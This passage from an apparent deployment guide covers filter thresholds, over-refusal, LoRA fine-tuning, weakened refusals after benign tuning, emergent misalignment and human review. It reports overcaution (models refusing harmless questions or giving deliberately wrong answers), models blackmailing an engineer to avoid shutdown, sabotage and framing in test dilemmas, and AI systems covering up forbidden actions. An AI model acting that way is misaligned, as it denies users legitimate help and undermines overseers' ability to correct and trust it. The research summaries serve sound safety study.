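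The score depends on official risk lists for organisms and toxins. A high *J* shows that a model's refusals follow those lists, but some of the refusals may still be wrong because the high-risk prompts described legitimate research.

### Setting a filter's threshold

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest stops 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. More than two-thirds of its blocks are mistakes, despite the seemingly low error rate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

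The table compares this setting with an invented stricter one and an invented looser one.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 97 | 3 | 594 | 14% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| Loose | 75 | 25 | about 50 | 60% |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one lets through 15 more harmful requests and spares about 148 harmless ones. To choose between them, the office has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one missed harmful request. If that number is *c*, the total cost is

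cost = *c* × harmful requests missed + harmless requests blocked

The loose setting causes the least harm overall if *c* is below about 10, the middle setting if it is between about 10 and 57, and the strict setting if it is above about 57. Few organisations will be able to justify an exact value of *c*, but most can say whether a miss is closer to five times or a hundred times as bad as a wrongful block.

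These results also depend on how common harmful requests are. If only 10 in 10,000 requests to the housing office are harmful, the middle setting stops 9 of them and still blocks about 200 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 20 is correct. The share of correct blocks will be far higher in a vendor's figures if half the requests in its test set are harmful.

The table also assumes that the model would have answered every harmful request. If the model would refuse 80 of the 100 without the filter, at most 20 harmful answers remain for the filter to prevent. At a 90% catch rate, it prevents 18, while the number of wrongful blocks stays nearly the same. It will prevent fewer if the disguised requests that get past the model also get past the filter. The office should therefore run its tests with the filter on and off.

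A random sample of 400 enquiries would contain about four harmful ones at the original rate, which is far too few to measure a catch rate. Even if the office adds 100 harmful cases, a measured catch rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either side.

### Refusals caused by retrieved text

As the previous section described, retrieved documents can make a model answer harmful questions more readily, even when the documents are safe. They can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RagRefuse, a test set in which each question comes with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which may be harmful. In one example, a harmless question about how to assess chest pain comes with ordinary clinical advice and a fake medical certificate for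 euthanasia.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the 263 harmless test questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Adding sets of entirely harmless passages had little effect on Llama's refusal rate. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled the rate, and it rose further as the number of harmful passages grew. Llama refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

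Some of these refusals may have been abstentions. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and the grading instructions counted saying that the question could not be answered as a refusal. If every passage was harmful, the passages may not have contained the answer to a harmless question. Both models were also small and are now old, so the 53.4% is a reason to test for the problem rather than an estimate of its size in a current system.

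Maskey and colleagues cut Llama's rate to 4.3% by adjusting the model's internal numbers as it generated text, without retraining it. They chose the settings using part of the test set, which probably makes the result look better than it should. A deployer can use this method only if it has access to the model's internals.

Suppose a tenant asks a housing office's assistant how to get the locks changed, and the search returns staff guidance on how abusive partners break into homes. If the assistant refuses to answer, the office should remove that passage and run the question again. If the assistant then answers, the office needs to fix its search or its document collection, and loosening a filter would not have helped.

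### What changes when the model does answer

Safety tuning can also affect answers that are not refusals. In *RefusalBench*, 52.8% of responses fully addressed the task, and another 15.8% addressed it but left out something substantial and added hedges or caveats. These partial answers were somewhat more common on benign prompts than on high-risk ones, where models were more likely to refuse outright. A team that counts only refusals would record these partial answers as successes.

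Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for less visible losses. They compared four open-weight models with copies whose weights they had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, in English and five other languages, and a separate model chose the more helpful answer. Native speakers of three of the languages checked about 100 comparisons each. When neither the speakers nor the model called a tie, the two agreed on the winner 88–93% of the time.

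On the hardest set of prompts, refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness. On the other two sets, the tuned models were still less helpful, although both versions refused about equally often. When both versions answered, the most common reasons for preferring one answer were that it gave more usable detail or covered the topic more broadly, followed by accuracy and clear structure. Tone was also assessed but was not a leading reason.

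In most cases, people writing in other languages lost more than English speakers did, and many also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Qwen3 was an exception, apparently because its safety tuning had less effect outside English. The judging model chose Qwen3's untuned version 57.4% of the time in English and 47.9% on average in four other languages.

Editing the weights could have caused some of these differences, so the researchers also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether their training included 20,000 English safety examples. English again showed the largest loss. This result supports the method, but it reproduces only the exception, so the main finding still depends on the edited models. An office whose tenants write in Arabic or Vietnamese should test in those languages and compare how much useful detail the answers contain.

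A model may even give a wrong answer instead of refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single refusal-related feature inside the model raised accuracy to 93%, so the model had not lost the information. The result comes from one old model and an artificial format, but counting refusals would miss this failure.

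Preference training can also narrow the range of answers. In its standard form, it aims for

P_new(*y*) ∝ P_old(*y*) × exp( *r*(*y*) / *β* )

where *r*(*y*) is the preference score of reply *y*, and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that warm and formal replies are equally likely at first, and 60% of raters prefer the formal one. In the usual model of preferences, the difference between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If *β* is 0.1, formal replies become about 58 times as likely as warm ones and make up 98% of the output. Real training may stop well short of this target, but it pushes in the same direction, and a modest majority taste can become close to a rule.

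The same arithmetic applies to opinions if raters lean one way on a contested question. The housing office could ask each candidate model 50 times whether the council should sell more of its homes to tenants, then count the positions taken, the refusals and the replies that set out several views.

### How far safety training carries over

Providers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations. When Anthropic assessed its Claude 4 models during their training, it found a large gap in this carry-over. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough for models used in chat, but it did not prepare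 models to act through software tools.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples whose replies also reasoned about ethics | about 3% |
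| Nearly three times as much of the same material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last result is the most surprising, because the advice chats looked nothing like the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's written principles, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

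Training a model on cases similar to the test could hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A deployer that tunes a model on the exact prompts its testers used to break it runs the same risk, and should reserve some kinds of attack for testing.

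In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Most of these experiments used older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

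Later Claude models have still misbehaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals to understand such behaviour and anticipate how training will shape it.

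The evidence is more encouraging for failures that are already defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Recognising a known failure in a new form is probably easier than avoiding one that nobody anticipated.

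The housing office needs to know whether its own use resembles the provider's training and tests. An assistant that behaves well when answering questions about repairs still needs new safety tests before the office lets it send emails or edit tenancy records.

### Strict or permissive defaults

Strict defaults are most justified when harm would be severe or permanent, and when it would fall on someone outside the conversation. A public assistant usually can't verify who is asking or why. If it wrongly refuses a tenant's request, the tenant can still telephone the office, but the organisation can't take back an answer that helped a violent man find his former partner.

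There is also a good case for permissive defaults, because harmful requests are rare and most of the people a strict filter blocks have done nothing wrong. A strict filter blocks some users more than others. Someone asking about domestic abuse, drug use in a neighbouring flat or a relative's suicide threat will use the words that trigger refusals. Yoon and colleagues also cite work on models that refused harmless requests associated with particular nationalities, religions and minorities. Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal in an automated process can stop all the later steps.

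An organisation is likely to notice harmful answers more than unnecessary refusals. A harmful answer may reach a newspaper, while a tenant who gets a stock refusal often just closes the page. If the office relies on complaints to set its thresholds, they will tend to become stricter over time. Reading a random sample of blocked requests every month would give the office some evidence of unnecessary refusals.

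The office can vary strictness by subject. It can be strict about weapons, since tenants have almost no legitimate reason to ask a housing assistant about them, and more permissive about subjects central to its work. The assistant should pass a possible disclosure of abuse to an officer straight away and show emergency contact details on the screen, because a stock refusal could do real damage. The legal-advice filter that blocked the boiler answer is far too strict for a landlord, whose tenants will ask about its duties every day.

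## Fine-tuning with small adapters

Fine-tuning, unlike prompts, documents and filters, changes the model's weights. It trains the model further on examples, such as a housing office's past enquiries and the replies its officers sent.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and produces a full new copy of the model, so many deployers leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small adapter. The leading method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

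### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. As text passes through the model, each matrix multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the text. If *W* now stands for just one of these matrices, LoRA freezes it and adds a correction:

output = *Wx* + (*α* / *r*) × *BAx*

*B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and their product *BA* is the same size as *W*. The rank, *r*, is the width of *B* and the height of *A*. The constant *α* scales the correction.

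A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, so each holds 65,536. Training adjusts these 131,072 numbers, which is 0.78% of the count in the original matrix.

This saving limits the changes that training can make. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row. If *B* is (2, 1, 0) and *A* is (1, 0, 3), the rows of *BA* are (2, 0, 6), (1, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 0), which are all multiples of *A*. At rank 16, *BA* is the sum of 16 matrices of this kind. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such matrices.

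Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so *BA* is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other.

### Separate or merged

After training, the deployer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add (*α* / *r*)*BA* to *W* and store the result. In one of Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 setups, the separate adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. Storing a hundred such adapters and one shared model would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies. One server can also hold several adapters and apply different ones to different requests.

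A merged model runs as fast as the original because it does no extra multiplication. In principle, subtracting the correction restores the original weights, but rounding can leave small differences, so undoing a merge exactly requires a saved copy of the original weights. Rounding during the merge can also change some answers, so the deployer should test the merged version.

An adapter adjusts one particular model's weights, so if the provider retires that model, the deployer has to train a new adapter for the replacement.

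### Choosing the settings

Researchers usually measure training progress by loss, in units called nats. Loss is lower when the model assigns more probability to the tokens in good replies. A difference of 0.01 nats means one model gives each correct token about 1% more probability than the other, on average. The team should calculate loss on examples kept out of training.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compares adapter ranks from 8 to 128 on two Qwen3 models trained on 5,000 examples. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, rank 32 was less than 0.003 nats worse, and rank 128 was less than 0.001 nats better. A rank of 32 or 64 is therefore a sensible starting point.

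A small dataset rarely fills an adapter's storage capacity. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, cites earlier work in which networks could store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. By those figures, 5,000 housing replies of 150 tokens each contain at most about 750,000 bits. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million weights and could store about 88 million bits, more than a hundred times as much.

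Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model draws on other parts of the text. Thinking Machines got much better results by also adapting the larger matrices that process each token separately. Attention-only adapters did worse even with as many weights as the adapters they were compared with, so it is better to adapt all layers.

The *learning rate* sets the size of each training step, and a poor choice can do far more damage than a poor choice of rank. O'Neill and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At three times that rate, some runs became unstable, and 16 runs of Llama 3.1 8B ended no better than the untrained model. The best LoRA rate was much lower, at 0.00005, in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained a different kind of model to classify unsafe prompts. *Learning Rate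 Matters* (2026) found that LoRA and its variants reached similar performance once each had a suitable rate, so a team should try at least three or four rates before concluding that LoRA doesn't work or switching to a more elaborate version.

*Stopping point.* In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, loss on held-out examples began to rise after about two passes through the data. Further passes did not improve the judged quality of the answers, and they weakened the model's ability to follow general instructions. Adding enough new examples to triple the total lowered the loss in every experiment, but the limit remained about two passes. The team should save the adapter at intervals so that it can go back to an earlier version.

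The training examples for those experiments were unusually clean because a model had drafted each reply, an evaluator had explained its faults, and the model had revised it until it passed. An archive of real correspondence contains mistakes, withdrawn policies and contradictory answers, and training on it makes the model more likely to repeat them.

Loss is a fair guide to quality when comparing runs of the same model on the same data, but a poor one for choosing between models. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than similar-sized Qwen models on some tasks but scored worse with the judges.

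### What adapters teach well

Adapters are good at changing the form of an answer. The clearest evidence is a case where they changed it too much. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. The models soon did well on both, but some then gave one-letter or one-word answers to unrelated questions about safety.

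Adapters suit house style and specialised vocabulary for the same reason. If officers write "void" for an empty council flat, a few hundred examples will make the model use the word the same way. They also suit classification, because the answer is one of a few fixed labels. The adapters in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* averaged about 83% accuracy on prompts like those in training.

Adapters are less reliable for teaching a model new facts. An adapter can store them, but training ties each fact to the wording of its examples. A model that has learned to write "24 hours" after "my boiler is broken and we have a newborn" may not do so when a tenant asks how long a baby can stay in a cold flat. The weights also don't record a fact's date or source. When the policy changes, staff can't find and delete the old deadline, and an answer based on it looks the same as one based on the new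 policy.

### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Early comparisons suggested that adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained on programming and mathematics with LoRA adapters learned less than fully fine-tuned models, but also forgot less of what they already knew. Some of the training sets were very large, up to about 20 billion tokens.

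Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if it is applied to all layers and has enough capacity. It falls behind when the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, and sometimes when each training step uses a large batch of examples. LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per pass. In Thinking Machines' tests, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a team that reuses its full fine-tuning rate will underestimate how well LoRA can perform.

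O'Neill and colleagues at the model-hosting company Baseten found a small but consistent gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In 72 comparisons across nine models and four customers' tasks, full fine-tuning always had equal or lower loss, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. The gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest, and few users would notice a gap this small.

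The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA can be larger on a classification task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports 84.6% accuracy for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LoRA, averaged over 15 runs of each. Both methods used learning rates fixed in advance. In a separate check, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its planned rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points lower. Much of the gap may therefore come from the choice of learning rate.

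*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices in structurally different ways, even when the resulting models score similarly. The difference can matter for safety, as the next experiments show. For most deployers, LoRA is the better default because it costs less, is easier to remove and loses very little quality.

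### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models with a single pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and replies. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B.

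Both models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers the LoRA runs on seven of the models.

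| Training data | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| School maths and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 | A few points at most, except in one model |

Llama 3.1 8B gave instructions for robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. One possible reason is that general instruction data like Alpaca consists of thousands of requests that the model always fulfils. The housing office's enquiries and replies look more like Alpaca than like maths problems, so the office should expect training on them to weaken its model's refusals somewhat.

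Fine-tuning on narrow data can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the same maths problems. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusals held up in the tests by Cao and colleagues.

Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. After training on the three instruction datasets, Llama 3.1 8B answered 34–59% of harmful requests with LoRA and 54–84% with full fine-tuning. Repeating a LoRA run with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 percentage points, so a safety test of one adapter does not cover another, even if the data and other settings are identical.

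Cao and colleagues also examined why the refusals weakened. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier worked almost perfectly at the end of the request in all 138 versions. At the last point before the answer began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models still represented the difference between the two kinds of request, but it had less effect on what they did. A test of whether the model can label a request as harmful would therefore probably miss the problem, so the deployer has to send harmful requests and read the replies.

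Vishnubhotla and colleagues caution that some reported losses may be measurement errors, because an automatic judge often rated their models' meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe. This is less of a concern for the study by Cao and colleagues, which used two judges and a separate category for incoherent answers. The number of passes through the training data may explain more of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased over the first two passes and declined later, while Cao and colleagues trained for one pass. A team aiming for quality would also stop after about two passes, which may well be when refusals are weakest.

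Adding examples of refusals to the training data helps only partly. With 250 to 1,000 of them mixed into the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times its rate before fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task leads a model to give harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. It differs from weakened refusals, which lead to harmful answers only when the request is harmful.

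Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause it.

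The often-quoted 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had the speaker end the friendship, while the insecure-code version had the speaker threaten the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both random seeds.

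Training a model on bad advice causes more misalignment than training it on bad code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, although some of the test sentences were themselves about safety and harm. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%.

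Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest test, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each kind, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 55% gives a shift of 0.5, because 55% is halfway between 10% and the worst possible rate, 100%. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Copies of the models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

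Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first depends on models above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the second study had 70 billion. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score, and the adapter may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because of that model's unusual design. Each pairing of model and dataset had only one training run.

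Several researchers have replied that the effect is less mysterious than it seems. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is partly predictable. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

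In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the effect permanently, but only when the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, further bad advice made the model misaligned again. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a small number of good examples has repaired an adapter.

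Stopping training early may prevent some of the harm. In the insecure-code experiments, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task, but they could not do this in any of the medical-advice runs. GPT-4o's tuning service did not offer intermediate versions, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Under hostile prompts, however, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules and found no convincing case of better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

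The training data in most of these experiments was deliberately bad, so the rates do not carry over to an ordinary business dataset. The risk for a deployer is that its archive contains more bad advice than anyone realises. After fine-tuning, the deployer should ask the model a few hundred ordinary questions on other subjects and compare the answers with the original model's. The original eight questions are too few, because in the tests by Domingues and colleagues the insecure-code models gave no misaligned answers to them but had become noticeably more discriminatory.

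### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning compared

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment lets us compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same task, because they told each model in the prompt how to format its answer both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on nearly every task, but the two 8-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found in 2021 that fine-tuning GPT-3 worked significantly better than putting a few examples in its prompt. Current models follow prompts far better than GPT-3 did, so a deployer should expect a smaller gain and measure it before paying for it.

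Fine-tuning and prompting also differ in how far their effects spread. Li and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on harmful data with models prompted to take on a harmful persona. The effect of fine-tuning weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, while the prompt's effect showed no such pattern. A deployer that wants one rule to apply to every answer should therefore try the prompt first.

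Neither experiment included retrieval, so a team that is choosing between retrieval and fine-tuning needs to test them on its own cases, separately and together. The practical differences are clearer:

| | Prompting | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team needs | A clear instruction | Current documents and a working search | Hundreds or thousands of checked examples |
| How to change one fact | Edit a line | Replace a document | Correct the examples, retrain and retest |
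| How to check an answer's source | Read the prompt | Read the retrieved passage | No direct way |
| Main side effect | Conflicts with other instructions | Misleading passages | Weaker refusals and changes in unrelated answers |

### Choosing a remedy

A team should find out why answers are failing before it decides to train anything.

1. Collect about 100 bad answers from real use, and save the exact input for each.
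2. Supply the correct document by hand, as in the test for retrieval faults. If that cures the answer, fix the document collection or the search.
3. If the answer is still wrong, give the same input to a new member of staff. If they can't tell what the organisation wants, rewrite the instruction.
4. If the content is right but the layout or labels vary, state the format and add two or three sample replies to the prompt. Where the software can enforce a fixed format, use that.
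5. Consider an adapter if the format or style still varies, or if the samples make each request too long or expensive.
6. Compare the adapter with the best prompt the team has, not with the prompt it started with.

Suppose the housing office does this and gets the following invented results:

| Cause | Bad answers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated fact | 58 | Retrieval |
| Unclear or contradictory instruction | 24 | Prompt |
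| Unstable format or tone | 13 | Sample replies, then perhaps an adapter |
| Correct facts and clear instruction, but faulty reasoning | 5 | A stronger model, more reasoning effort or an officer |

An adapter could help with at most 13 of these 100 answers, and the sample replies may fix most of those.

### The office's outdated replies

The housing office in the opening example fine-tuned its model on old correspondence, and the model now generates replies telling a family with a newborn to wait five working days. The office wanted replies that sounded like its own officers, and it got them. But the correspondence also contained the old deadline, so training made both the style and the deadline more probable.

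The office should first detach the adapter and rerun the boiler question without retrieval. If "five working days" no longer appears in the answer, the adapter was the source. The office should then leave the adapter off the live system, put the current policy in the index and add three good sample replies to the prompt, which may be enough.

If the tone is still wrong, the office can train a new adapter on cleaner data. It can include a policy passage in each training example and rewrite the reply so that its deadline comes from that passage. This is better than deleting every reply with an old deadline, which would also work but would remove most of the examples about repairs. The deadlines should vary between examples, with some invented passages that give deadlines of 12 hours or eight days. If the deadline were always 24 hours, the model could learn to give that number regardless of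 the passage.

Before the new adapter goes live, the office should run these tests on it, with the original model as a comparison:

- Supply a passage with a deadline that appears nowhere in the training data, such as 36 hours, and check that the reply uses it.
- Supply no passage, and check that the reply gives no deadline.
- Send the harmful requests that the original model refused.
- Ask ordinary questions that have nothing to do with housing.

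An organisation should train at least two adapters with different seeds and test both, since one may weaken the model's refusals more than the other. It will also need to record which base model, examples and settings produced the adapter it chose, and to check whether fine-tuning has given it new legal duties.

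## Placing human review

Some wrong answers will remain however well a team writes its prompt and trains its adapter, and many organisations rely on staff to catch them. Review can also make answers worse, so it needs testing like any other part of the configuration.

### What the office has to decide

A rule that "an officer checks the replies" leaves most of the design open.

| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
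|---|---|---|
| Which outputs | All, a random sample, or those that a rule picks out | Workload, and how many errors nobody looks for |
| When | Before the reply goes out, or afterwards | Whether review can prevent harm or only repair it |
| What the officer sees | The draft alone, or also the tenant's message and the retrieved policy | Whether the officer can check the facts or only judge how the draft reads |
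| Who judges first | The officer or the model | How far the draft steers the officer |
| How much time | Seconds or minutes per case | How many cases one officer can handle, and how carefully |
| Who may overrule | Any officer, or only a manager | Whether a disagreement changes the reply |

The office could hold every reply to a household with a baby until an officer approves it, and check a random sample of the rest the next day. Checking afterwards is enough when a phone call can put a mistake right, but not for a refusal of emergency housing, because the family may have nowhere to sleep by the time an officer opens the file.

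If officers need a manager's signature to change a draft but not to approve one, they will tend to approve it. Letting them overrule drafts freely also has drawbacks. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hiring that linked managers' exceptions to test-based recommendations with shorter employee tenure, which suggests that some managers were overruling good advice. An organisation could reasonably let any officer correct a draft that departs from the policy, but let only managers make exceptions to the policy.

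### When review reduces errors

Suppose the model gets 10% of replies wrong. Officers correct 60% of those errors, but they also spoil 3% of the correct replies, for instance by replacing a new deadline with the old one they remember. The share of replies that are wrong after review is

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

where *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that officers correct (the catch rate), and *s* is the share of correct replies that they spoil. The next table applies this to 1,000 replies and adds a case in which officers correct only 25% of errors.

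| | Officers correct 60% | Officers correct 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts from the model | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 25 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 27 | 27 |
| Wrong replies sent | 67 (6.7%) | 102 (10.2%) |

In the second case, the office pays for review and sends out more wrong replies than it would without it. Review reduces errors only if officers correct more replies than they spoil, so that *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The break-even catch rate is therefore

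*c* = *s*(1 − *e*) / *e* = 0.03 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 27%

This figure rises quickly as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more good replies to spoil:

| Model's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 2% | Impossible |

Upgrading the model without changing the review process can turn a useful check into a harmful one. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a model error is on average five times as harmful as one an officer introduces, the break-even rate at 10% falls from 27% to about 5%.

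Choosing which replies to review can save much of the work. For example, a simple rule might flag every draft for which the search found no policy. Suppose this selects 200 of the 1,000 replies, containing half of the errors. If officers still correct 60% of errors and spoil 3% of good replies, they would correct 30 errors and spoil about 5 good replies, a net gain of about 25. Reviewing all 1,000 gives a net gain of 33. The office would therefore get roughly three-quarters of the benefit from a fifth of the reviewing, and officers would have more time for each case.

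### Whether people correct the model or copy it

The arithmetic depends on the catch rate, which experiments have often found to be low. One reason is automation bias, a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and says its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

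Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased hiring recommendations. They recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions across 16 occupations from the 528 who gave usable data. For each job, participants read five resumes and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Participants chose once without AI advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

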